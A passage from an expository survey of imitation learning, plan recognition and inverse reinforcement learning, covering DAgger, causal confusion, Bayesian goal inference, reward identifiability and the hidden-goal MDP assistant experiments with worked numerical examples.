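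Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a floating track. A human player supplied the steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of how to act right next to one. DAgger's player reached that position in training, was given the correct action and learned to get free.

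The Mario expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and choose actions for any number of situations. A human expert has less time. In the kart experiment, 15 laps of about 1,000 decisions each, at five decisions a second, come to about 50 minutes of steering. That is acceptable for a game, but DAgger is no longer learning by observation, because the person has to judge situations the learner got into, on top of doing their own work. An assistant like CAP gets such corrections without extra work from the user.

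### When demonstrations are enough

Later theory narrowed the gap between plain cloning and DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the log loss and measured error over whole demonstrations instead of single steps. The idea is easiest to see when the person always does the same thing in the same situation and the program chooses from a finite set of policies that includes the person's.

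If a wrong candidate departs from the person's behaviour somewhere in a run with probability δ, the chance that it matches all of n recorded runs is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 runs, we can be 95% confident that every candidate still matching the data departs in at most about 1% of runs. Even if a departure ruins all 100 steps of a run, the expected loss is at most about one step per run. For a given δ, this bound grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square.

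This is consistent with the earlier bound. A policy that departs from the person's behaviour once in every hundred runs of 100 steps may have a per-step error rate of only 0.01%, which also makes T²ε equal to 1. Fixing ε at 1% while T grows ignores the extra data in longer demonstrations.

However, the conditions are demanding. The set of candidate policies must include the person's own and must not become harder to learn as the task gets longer. If the total reward at stake is also fixed, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the task's length. Foster and colleagues found that, under these conditions, DAgger-style questioning offers no general improvement without further assumptions about the candidates. The kart experiment probably does not meet these conditions, because its controller was a linear function of the pixels in a shrunken image, and a human player's steering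 is unlikely to be so simple.

Continuous controls add another difficulty, since a predicted steering angle will almost never match the driver's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed that for some problems, the error of any smooth, deterministic copy grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic and small disturbances die out by themselves. So whether cloning suffices depends on the task, and a low prediction error doesn't guarantee that it will.

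### Causal confusion

A cloned policy can also predict the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. Suppose a recording has 200 steps, and the driver brakes for 20 of them in a row. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on only two steps, when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops, so its error rate is 1%. But when the network drives by this rule, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

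De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but showed one network in each pair the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. These networks needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings more accurately but played worse.

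De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Wang and colleagues of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for the other network. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. The result is consistent with causal confusion, but collisions varied widely between runs, and the comparison did not isolate the cause. The experiments with the added number are more convincing because the researchers knew exactly which cue was false.

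More recordings of the same kind won't fix this, because the light and the brake go together in all of them. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset works in practice. One way is to ask the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions. This took far fewer questions than DAgger in the control tasks, but it did not work in the Atari games. The other way is to let the network act with different subsets and compare total scores. This worked within tens of attempts in the control tasks, and in Pong it brought the score back to that of a comparable network that had never seen the number. But this method needs a score, which someone can provide only if they know what the person was trying to achieve.

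More recent methods try to avoid both requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the case where the misleading cue is the person's previous action, and works from recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead vary the situation in which a demonstration starts. Because the experimenter chooses that situation, no earlier action can have caused it, so a cue that only reflects past actions is no longer related to what the person does first. They tested this on two small control problems, so it is unclear how well it would work on something as cluttered as a computer screen.

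### Means and ends

The main argument for copying is that it needs no theory of goals. Nobody has to list the goals a person might have, and risk leaving out the true one, or assume a value for β. Recordings are easy to make, and van Lent and Laird note that people can demonstrate skills they cannot put into words, such as riding a bicycle. If the person is competent, the program can take the same actions, and the situations stay much the same, a good predictor may be enough. The same reasoning supports models that predict a phone user's next action.

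The weakness of copying is that it treats everything the person does regularly as equally worth doing. Suppose a courier takes the ring road every morning because a bridge is closed. A program trained on those mornings learns to turn right at a particular junction. When the bridge reopens, the program may keep turning right, because that is all it learned. If the bridge had been open all along and the courier had never noticed it, the recordings would be identical, and the program would copy the oversight too. Another year of the same recordings would only make the program more likely to turn right.

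A program that knew the destination could plan a new route over the bridge. But the copied policy doesn't include the destination, and the courier may want to take the ring road for its own sake, perhaps for the view. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the missing goal by looking for a reward function that would make turning right a sensible choice.

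## Inferring goals from behaviour, 1986–2009

Researchers worked on plan recognition before they tried to recover reward functions. Plan recognition searches a prepared library for plans that would explain a person's actions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function without such a library.

### Plan recognition by logic

Henry Kautz and James Allen published a general logical account of plan recognition, *Generalized Plan Recognition*, in 1986. Kautz gave a fuller version in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991). It covers keyhole recognition, in which the person being observed makes no effort to be understood.

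Kautz's example has four activities that people pursue for their own sake. Hiking involves going to the woods, and hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to a bank, and cashing a cheque involves only going to a bank. An observer who sees someone get a gun can't deduce that the person is going hunting, because the library contains only the rule that hunters get guns, not that everyone who gets a gun hunts.

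Kautz closes the gap by assuming that the library is complete. Every step must then belong to one of the four activities, so the person is either hunting or robbing a bank. If the person next goes to a bank, they could be robbing it, or they could be hunting and also cashing a cheque for unrelated reasons. Under Kautz's rule, the observer prefers the explanation with the fewest activities and concludes that this is a robbery. If the observer already knows that it isn't one, they conclude by the same rule that the person is hunting and cashing a cheque.

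This account makes every assumption explicit, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. In most towns, though, the conclusion would be wrong.

### What probabilities add

Suppose that on a given day 5% of people go hunting, 20% cash a cheque and one in 10,000 robs a bank, and that these activities are independent. When someone gets a gun, hunting is 500 times as probable as robbery. When the same person goes to a bank, the probability of both hunting and cashing a cheque is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for robbery, so the chance of a robbery is about 1%, even though robbery is the simplest explanation.

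Kautz acknowledges that a major strength of the probabilistic approach is its ability to represent some plans as more likely than others from the start. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman developed that approach from the late 1980s and published a full account, *A Bayesian Model of Plan Recognition*, in 1993. Goldman, Geib and Miller point out in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (1999) that Bayesian inference still favours simple explanations when the individual plans are equally likely, because each extra plan multiplies the probability by a number below one. It can also distinguish between explanations that are equally simple but not equally likely.

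In their own example, an astronaut on a space station opens an access panel and starts a generator, which could begin a plan to increase the power supply or one to raise the oxygen level. Each explanation involves one plan, so Kautz and Allen's rule can't choose between them. A prior probability can favour one plan over the other, and it can depend on the circumstances. If the astronaut has just noticed a drop in oxygen, the oxygen plan becomes more probable even before the astronaut opens the panel.

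An action the astronaut does not take is also evidence. The oxygen plan has a third step, starting the oxygen generator. Goldman and colleagues assume that a person picks at random among the actions currently open to them. Suppose the two plans are equally probable after the first two steps, and the astronaut also has routine checks to do, one available at a time. Under the oxygen plan, the astronaut would do a check next only half the time. Three checks in a row are therefore eight times as probable under the power plan, and seeing them lowers the probability of the oxygen plan from 50% to 11%. The earlier systems could not reason this way because they did not treat observations as a sequence in time.

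Goldman and colleagues also allow for actions with no further purpose. Operators of control systems often glance at a temperature reading when they have nothing else to do, and a recogniser that must assign every glance to a larger plan will infer plans the operators don't have.

### Where the prior comes from

All of this requires numbers, and the researchers had few. Charniak and Goldman (1989) write in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* that they would have liked to collect statistics but had no idea how.

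Charniak and Goldman's paper shows how much an inference can depend on a prior probability. When a text mentions a death and then a rope in a closet, most readers suspect a hanging. Someone who knew the same two facts about a real household would be much less inclined to, because closets contain all sorts of things. Charniak and Goldman explain the difference with one parameter, E, the prior probability that two things are the same object, here the rope in the closet and the rope a hanging would have required. Under their assumptions, the rope multiplies the probability of a hanging by roughly 1 + E/P(rope), where P(rope) is the probability that an arbitrary object is a rope. If one killing in a thousand is a hanging and E equals P(rope), the probability rises only to two in a thousand. If E is a hundred times P(rope), it rises to about one in ten.

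Story writers mention things that matter to the plot, which justifies a high E for stories. An assistant that watches ordinary work should use the lower value, because it sees whatever is on the screen. A file open all morning may be unrelated to the person's current goal.

Carroll and Charniak (1991), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Marker-Passing Techniques for Plan-Recognition*, define a plan's prior probability as its share of all the plans that explain a large collection of stories. The prior for supermarket shopping, for example, is the number of supermarket trips among those plans divided by the total number of plans. This definition is clear, but the priors would reflect how common plans are in the stories rather than in real life. Priors from a collection of crime novels would put the probability of bank robbery far too high for an assistant working in a real bank.

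Kautz raised a different objection, that a rich enough language can describe infinitely many plans and a program can't store a probability for each. *Wimp3*, the story reader in *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (1990), dealt with this by adding hypotheses word by word as it read. When a character went to a liquor store, for instance, it added the hypothesis that the character planned to buy liquor. It expanded only hypotheses that were not too improbable. Calculating the probabilities was slow, so Carroll and Charniak used an upper bound that was quick to compute to discard poor candidates before the full calculation.

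The programs still depended on a library of plans written by hand. If a person found a new way to reach a familiar goal, their actions would match none of these plans. Replacing the library with a planner avoids this problem, because a planner can work out good ways to reach any given goal.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a good policy. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the opposite problem of finding the reward function from the behaviour and a model of the environment. Economists had already tried something similar. In a 1978 study that Russell cites, Thomas Sargent estimated firms' demand for labour on the assumption that they plan ahead rationally.

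Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions are consistent with a given policy. Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and let γ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of each later step. The value of a state to someone who always follows policy π is the reward there plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

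V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The policy is optimal if no single change of action leads to a better next state on average. For every state s and every action a, therefore:

Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

R(s) does not appear in this condition, because the person receives it whichever action they choose. Solving the first equation for V and substituting gives a condition on the rewards alone. With R as a list of rewards, I as the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a as tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, it is:

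(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

In a simple example, a student spends each hour in a library or a café and can switch at the end of the hour. She always chooses the library next. The hourly rewards are L for the library and C for the café, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying in the library forever is worth L/(1 − 0.9), or 10L. Starting in the café is worth C + 0.9 × 10L, or C + 9L. Her policy is optimal if 10L is at least C + 9L, that is, if L ≥ C.

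Her behaviour shows only that she likes the library at least as much as the café, so she might love both or hate both. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, in this and every other problem, because it makes both sides of the inequality zero. Any behaviour is optimal for someone who wants nothing. Russell had already observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

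Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the person's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, which a linear programme can find efficiently. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the method assigns the library 1 and the café −1. This implies that the student dislikes the café, though she has given no sign of it. They also add a penalty for large rewards, but in this example it changes nothing until it is strong enough to make both rewards zero. The heuristic picks out one answer, but by convention rather than because of anything the student did.

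### Rewards that differ without changing the policy

A year before, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had described a whole family of interchangeable rewards in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential. Then add this term to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, and it never changes which policy is best. Over three states, the discounted terms add up to γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two Φ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later state. In an endless sequence, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the person starts, so no choice can affect it.

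Suppose the student receives a reward of 1 for each hour in the library and 0 for each hour in the café. The library has a potential of 10 and the café has a potential of 0. The last two columns show the total value of each move if she acts optimally afterwards.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library to library | 1 | −1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
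| Library to café | 1 | −10 | −9 | 9.1 | −0.9 |
| Café to library | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Café to café | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Under the original reward, she enjoys every hour in the library. Under the new one, she gets nothing for being there but gains 9 by walking in and loses 9 by walking out. Under both rewards, the better move from either place is worth 0.9 more than the other, so she behaves identically. Because the gaps are equal, the Boltzmann model also predicts the same rate of mistakes.

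This ambiguity is harmless for an assistant that only has to plan. The cancellation doesn't depend on which moves are possible, so both rewards would still have the same optimal actions if the library closed at noon. The courier's case is more serious. While the bridge is closed, a reward for arriving early and a reward for driving on the ring road both make the right turn optimal. These rewards are not shaped versions of each other, and their optimal routes differ once the bridge reopens.

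### Matching what the person achieves

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed how a learner can perform well without identifying the expert's true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. For a driver, the features might record whether the car is in the right-hand lane and whether it has hit something. A policy's expected total reward is then w·μ, where μ lists the policy's expected discounted total for each feature.

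The algorithm estimates the person's feature totals from demonstrations and computes the totals for an arbitrary starting policy. It then looks for weights under which the person scores higher than every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights and repeats the process until the widest margin falls below a chosen tolerance. Some mixture of the policies found then has nearly the same feature totals as the person.

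The guarantee holds because the reward is linear. Suppose the person's totals are 60 for the right-hand lane and 2 for collisions, and the copy's are 58 and 2.5. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1, so the total rewards differ by at most 2, the larger of the two gaps, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm may never recover the person's reward function, but that its policy performs nearly as well as the person's under that function. The algorithm also needs few iterations.

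They tested it in a driving simulator with several styles of driving, each demonstrated for about two minutes. In one of them the driver deliberately hit other cars, and the algorithm learned to do this too.

That result fits the guarantee, which is only that the copy will perform about as well as the person. The guarantee holds even if the person's driving is far from optimal, because matching feature totals give matching rewards. It fails if the list of features omits something the driver cares about. If a driver slows down near schools and no feature records schools, the copy can match every total and still drive past them at full speed.

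### A probability for every reward

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir (2007), keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. The calculation is the one for folders, with a reward function in place of the goal:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) · Π exp(β · Q(s,a,R)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s,a′,R))

The product runs over the recorded pairs of state and action, and each factor is the probability that a Boltzmann policy gives to the recorded action in that state. An action that would be a mistake under a given reward therefore lowers that reward's probability without ruling it out. The prior P(R) can express an expectation such as "most states don't matter much", and later researchers learned the prior from data.

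In the courier example, suppose the prior is 0.9 for wanting to arrive early and 0.1 for liking the ring road. With the bridge closed, both rewards make the right turn equally probable, so a year of mornings leaves the prior unchanged. Suppose that once the bridge reopens, a courier in a hurry would turn right 10% of the time and one who likes the ring road would do so 95% of the time. After one more right turn, multiplying each prior by the probability of that turn gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, which makes the two explanations almost equally probable. A second right turn raises the probability that the courier likes the ring road to 91%, so two turns after the circumstances changed were more informative than a year of turns before.

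There are usually too many reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with a Markov chain, which moves through the space of reward functions in small steps and spends more time where the posterior is high. They show that the average of the sampled reward functions is enough to choose a policy. A policy's total reward is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, so scoring a policy under the average reward function gives the same expected total as scoring it under each function and averaging the scores.

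### Maximum entropy and taxi routes

Brian Ziebart and colleagues approached the ambiguity from another direction in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Many distributions over paths have the same feature totals as the demonstrations. They choose the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no path beyond what the totals require. When each action has a certain outcome, the probability of a path is:

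P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Σ exp(w·f(path′))

Here f(path) lists the path's feature totals, and the sum covers all paths between the same endpoints. Learning adjusts the weights until the model's expected totals equal the observed ones. If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight for motorways goes up.

The maximum entropy model resembles the Boltzmann model that Ramachandran and Amir use, but it applies to whole paths. Suppose a driver can turn left and go straight to the destination, or turn right and reach a second junction with two ways on. All three routes take the same time. A model that chooses at each junction gives the left-hand route a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, while the maximum entropy model gives each route 1/3. Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a flaw, since nothing about the left-hand route makes it better. The uneven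 split would be correct, however, for a driver who does decide at each junction.

They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the features included road type, speed, number of lanes and the turns between segments. Each method had to predict the route of a trip from its start and end.

| Method | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
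|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72% | 43% |
| Maximum margin | 75% | 47% |
| Boltzmann model, junction by junction | 77% | 50% |
| Maximum entropy | 79% | 53% |

The maximum entropy method performed best, but only by a small margin. A model that assumed taxi drivers take the fastest road predicted most of the distance correctly, and learning their preferences added seven percentage points. About two of those points came from the choice between the two probabilistic models.

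In these tests, the program was given the taxi's destination. Ziebart and colleagues also used the model to infer the destination from the beginning of a trip, which required a prior over destinations. Suppose each minute of driving has a weight of −1, and count only the best route to each place. After four minutes, a taxi reaches a point that is on the best route to the airport but would add three minutes to a trip to the stadium. The path so far is e³, or about 20, times as probable for a trip to the airport as for one to the stadium. If 80% of trips go to the stadium and 20% to the airport, the airport is now the more likely destination, with a probability of 83%. The program learned the policy from the recorded routes, but the prior required a separate count of where people go.

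### Do people infer goals in this way?

Baker and colleagues asked whether human observers make the same calculation. They call the idea inverse planning, because the observer works backwards from actions to goals, using a model of how a rational agent would plan. In the experiment with the dot and the maze, they calculated a posterior over the three marked goals at several points along each path and compared it with the viewers' average ratings.

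The predictions of a model in which the dot keeps one goal throughout correlated with viewers' ratings at about 0.8. Allowing the goal to change along the way raised the correlation to about 0.97. If a dot travels towards one goal for ten steps and then turns towards another, a fixed-goal model has to explain the whole path by a single destination, whereas the viewers concluded that the dot's goal had changed.

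A much cruder rule that considered only the latest move did almost as well, so this experiment is weak evidence for inverse planning. A second experiment distinguished between the two explanations by showing viewers more of the path and asking what the goal had been at an earlier moment. The model with changing goals reached about 0.95, while the crude rule dropped to about 0.8 and the fixed-goal model to below 0.6. In a third experiment, viewers saw several indirect paths to the same goal and predicted the next one. A model with subgoals fitted their predictions best, because repeated detours through the same spot suggest that the agent wants to pass through it.

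The experimenters designed the paths and the dot had no real goal, so the agreement shows how people interpret behaviour but does not measure how often they are right. The first two experiments also provide little evidence about priors, because the goals were equally probable at the outset and viewers had not seen the dot make earlier trips.

### The person these methods assume

Kautz's theory applies only to correct plans, and Ng and Russell's condition requires every observed action to be optimal. Ramachandran and Amir, Ziebart and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues allow mistakes, but only random ones that are less likely the worse they are. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for almost any kind of mistake, but the learned policy reproduces the mistake's effects.

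The methods also assume that the person would act the same way if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as acting optimally in isolation, and show that it is not the best way to behave if the person wants the observer to learn. A courier teaching a program the way to the depot might drive an unusual route to demonstrate something, but a program that assumed keyhole recognition would mistake that route for a preference.

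A less visible assumption is that the person knows what the observer knows about the environment. Suppose the courier wants only to arrive early and hasn't heard that the bridge is open. The courier will turn right every morning, and by the fifth day the Bayesian calculation above will give a probability of more than 99.9% that the courier is fond of the ring road.

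## Learning a user's policy and goals in order to help, 2007–2014

An assistant that has worked out where the courier is heading still has to decide whether and how to help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a Microsoft Research prototype that made this decision for users of the spreadsheet program Excel. It monitored mouse and keyboard events and estimated the probability of each of about 40 problems a user might have. It also estimated how likely the user was to want help at that moment. When this probability passed a threshold the user had set, a small window opened with suggestions. If the user ignored it, the window briefly apologized and closed.

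The evidence was general signs of trouble, such as searching through several menus, undoing a recent action or pausing after a burst of activity. Some signs had a half-life measured in actions, so a menu search counted for less with each action the user took afterwards.

To find out which signs to use, Horvitz and colleagues first had human experts do the program's job. The experts sat in another room, watched the screens of people working on spreadsheet tasks and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could infer users' goals this way, but found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously and tried out the features it mentioned. The experts then read this as a sign that they had guessed the goal correctly.

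Experts also supplied the probabilities in the Excel prototype, and learning them from records of use was still a research project. Microsoft derived the Office Assistant from Lumière and shipped it with Office 97. The Assistant left out the unprompted offers and showed its inferences only when the user asked for help.

### The hidden-goal MDP

Fern and colleagues wanted a general method that would not need a new hand-built model of the user for every application. The designer describes the environment and the possible goals, and the assistant learns about the person. At a conference in 2007, they called the model an assistant POMDP. A POMDP is a Markov decision process (MDP) in which part of the state is hidden. By 2014 they called it a hidden-goal MDP, since the goal is the only hidden part.

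The model has nine components. The right-hand column gives examples from one of the experiments, a computer game in which a person cooks one of eight dishes.

| Component | Meaning | In the kitchen game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | Where each ingredient is, what is mixed or heated, which shelf door is open |
| G | A finite set of goals | The eight dishes |
| A | The person's actions | Open a door, fetch, pour, mix, heat, bake, put back |
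| A′ | The assistant's actions, usually including doing nothing | The same, except pouring and putting back |
| T(s,g,a,s′) | The probability that action a leads from s to s′ | Opening one shelf door closes the other |
| R(s,g,a) | The reward for each action | −1 for each action except pouring |
| π(a\|s,g) | The person's policy | How likely someone making a given dish is to fetch the flour next |
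| I_S | The probability of each starting state | How the kitchen looks at the beginning |
| I_G | The prior over goals | How often the person makes each dish |

The person and the assistant take turns until one of them reaches the goal. All rewards are from the person's point of view, so the assistant's task is to maximize the person's expected total reward.

At first the assistant lacks accurate values for π and I_G, and the designer normally supplies the rest. The assistant's task is much easier than inverse reinforcement learning because the designer has already specified what each goal is worth. The assistant only has to find out which goal the person has, and the end of the episode reveals that. An observer who sees a finished cake can be fairly sure the cook was making a cake, whereas an observer who watches the student in the library, however long, cannot tell whether she loves it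 or only dislikes the café more.

The formulation assumes that the person's goal is on the designer's list. Fern and colleagues had no method for adding new goals, because the assistant observes actions but never observes goals directly. The formulation also assumes that the person's policy is memoryless, meaning it depends only on the present state and the goal. Earlier actions therefore matter only if the state includes a record of them. The kitchen recipes require some steps in a certain order, so the group added the history of actions to the state.

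The person also ignores the assistant's presence. They can respond to what the assistant has done, for instance by walking through a door it has opened, because the open door is part of the state. But they don't wonder why it opened the door, wait for help, or try to make their goal obvious. Later research dropped this assumption and studied people who do take the assistant into account.

In a follow-up paper, Fern and colleagues examine another assumption, that the person can see the whole state. Their example is a cook who doesn't know which cupboard holds an ingredient and opens one after another. If the assistant models a fully informed cook, opening these cupboards doesn't fit any sensible way of making a dish, and the assistant has trouble inferring the goal. They propose including the cook's beliefs in the assistant's model. The assistant could then recognise that the cook is searching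 and point to the right cupboard. The same change would help with the courier who hasn't heard that the bridge is open, but it makes the problem larger, because the assistant has to consider many possible beliefs for each state of the kitchen.

Finding the best possible help is hard even when π and I_G are known. Fern and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has only one possible outcome. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them.

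The proof relies on a contrived case in which the goal is to make one clause of a logical formula true. The person and the assistant take turns setting variables, and the person sets theirs at random, so the person's actions give no useful information about which clause matters until the episode is over. Someone opening folders or cooking usually reveals their goal within a few steps. Fern and colleagues depend on this, and use simple approximate rules instead of an exact solution.

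### Counting with a head start

The assistant counts goals and actions after each episode, as in the folder example, but the goal counts fill up much faster than the action counts. In the kitchen, the prior consists of only eight numbers, and every meal adds to one of them. The policy has a separate set of probabilities for each combination of state and dish, and Fern and colleagues put the number of states in an earlier version of the kitchen at about 140,000. Most combinations will never occur while the assistant is in use.

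Fern and colleagues therefore start with a policy computed by planning. They remove the assistant's actions from the environment, calculate Q(s,a,g) for a person working alone, and turn these values into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. The program needs to do this calculation only once per environment, because a kitchen or a folder tree works the same way for every user.

A Dirichlet distribution determines how quickly the person's recorded actions override the Boltzmann policy. It is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities, in this case over all the policies that the person might have in a given state with a given goal. In practice it works like a number of imaginary observations made before the first real one. If α₀ is that number, π̂ is the Boltzmann policy, and the person has chosen action a on n_a of n occasions, the average estimate is:

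π(a|s,g) = (α₀ · π̂(a|s,g) + n_a) / (α₀ + n)

In the earlier folder example, someone at the top level who wants Lectures can open Teaching, with a value of −2, or Office, with a value of −4. With K = 1, the Boltzmann policy gives Teaching a probability of 0.88 and Office 0.12. A prior strength of 5 turns these into 4.4 imaginary choices of Teaching and 0.6 of Office. If the person then heads for Lectures four times, opening Teaching once and Office three times, the estimate becomes (4.4 + 1)/9, or 0.60, for Teaching and (0.6 + 3)/9, or 0.40, for Office. Raw counts would give 0.25 for Teaching and 0.75 for Office.

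The next table shows the estimated probability of opening Teaching if the person continues in the same proportion.

| Choices of Teaching and Office | Raw counts | α₀ = 1 | α₀ = 5 | α₀ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 10 and 30 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 100 and 300 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

After four choices, the prior improves the estimate if the three visits to Office were accidents, because 0.60 is then closer to the truth than 0.25. But if the person goes through Office most of the time, perhaps because they remember the folders in that order, the prior makes the assistant slower to learn this. With a strength of 50, the prior would still distort the assistant's estimate after 40 trips.

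The imaginary observations also keep every probability above zero, so the assistant never rules out the true goal just because the person does something new.

Recorded actions are especially useful when planning cannot distinguish between alternatives. If two routes to a goal are equally short, the Boltzmann policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If the person then takes the upper route ten times in a row, a prior strength of 5 raises its estimated probability to (2.5 + 10)/15, or 0.83. The assistant can use this preference to open the right door for the person.

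But what the assistant learns about one combination of state and goal does not carry over to others, because each has its own counts. Learning that the person goes to Lectures through Office, for example, leaves the estimates for Exams unchanged. In a large environment, the assistant therefore relies on the planned policy most of the time, however long it watches.

Fern and colleagues began with an uninformative prior over goals and suggested that observations of many people could provide a better one. They usually add a Laplace correction, which in its simplest form adds one to each goal's count. If a cook had eight possible dishes and six of the first ten meals were soup, soup would get a probability of 7/18, or about 0.39, and a dish the cook had never made would get 1/18, or about 0.06.

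### Averaging over goals

Once it has updated the posterior, the assistant calculates a score for each action it could take:

H(s,a) = Σ P(g | history) · Q_g(s,a)

The sum is over all the goals, and Q_g(s,a) is the value of the assistant taking action a when the goal is g and then helping as well as possible. The program calculates this value by treating the person as a part of the environment that responds to each of the assistant's actions according to π. It therefore uses the learned policy both to determine how strongly each of the person's actions counts for or against a goal and to predict what the person will do after receiving help.

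POMDP researchers call this the QMDP rule. Its choice can differ from the best action for the most probable goal. For example, a person in a grid of rooms may want wood (probability 0.4), gold (0.3) or food (0.3). The wood is through the left door, and the gold and food are both through the upper door. Wood is the most likely goal, but an assistant following the rule opens the upper door because it has a 60% chance of being the right one.

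The rule gives no value to gathering information, because it is based on the assumption that the assistant will know the goal by its next turn. Suppose a cook is equally likely to be making either of two dishes, and the next few steps are the same for both. Fetching the right special ingredients would save the cook four actions, while asking which dish it is carries a penalty equal to one action. Under the rule, asking scores 3 and doing nothing scores 4, because the assistant is assumed to learn the dish by the next turn without asking. The comparison comes out the same at the next turn, and the assistant may keep waiting until the cook has fetched the ingredients.

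This weakness mattered little in the experiments, where the assistant could not ask questions and people's actions usually revealed their goals. Fern and colleagues suggest that an assistant could handle questions by searching a few turns ahead, since it would then consider what it might learn from the answer.

Even the simple rule can take too much computation, because the values Q_g depend on π and the program must recalculate them whenever π changes. One shortcut keeps the original Boltzmann policy throughout, so the program can calculate the values in advance. Another is rollout, which estimates the value of an action by simulating it and then simulating the person finishing the task alone. Rollout therefore assumes the assistant will help only once.

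### Opening doors and fetching ingredients

Fern and colleagues tested the assistant on twelve computer science graduate students at Oregon State University, who played two games. In the doorman game, the student starts at the centre of a grid of 49 squares and has to collect a resource such as wood, food or gold. Every square has four doors. Only one door can be open at a time, and an open door closes after one step. After each of the student's actions, the assistant can open a door. If it opens the wrong one, the student opens another, which takes the same number of actions as if the assistant had done nothing.

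Mistakes do more harm in the kitchen game, which has two shelves with three ingredients each. If the assistant fetches an ingredient the recipe doesn't need, the student may have to put it back. The assistant can take several actions in a row and ends its turn by choosing to do nothing. It isn't allowed to pour ingredients into the bowl, since nobody can undo that.

The table compares the number of actions the students took with the minimum needed without help. The savings are averages over trials.

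| Game | How the assistant chose actions | Optimal actions without help | Student's actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman | Rollout, with the updated policy | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman | Planning, with the original Boltzmann policy | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen | Rollout, with the original policy | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen | Planning, with the original policy | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

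In the doorman game, an assistant that opened doors at random would save 25% of the actions, and one that knew the goal would save 78%. The assistant could not save every action because the student always had to open the first door before the assistant had any evidence. Rollout therefore achieved about 70% of the possible savings.

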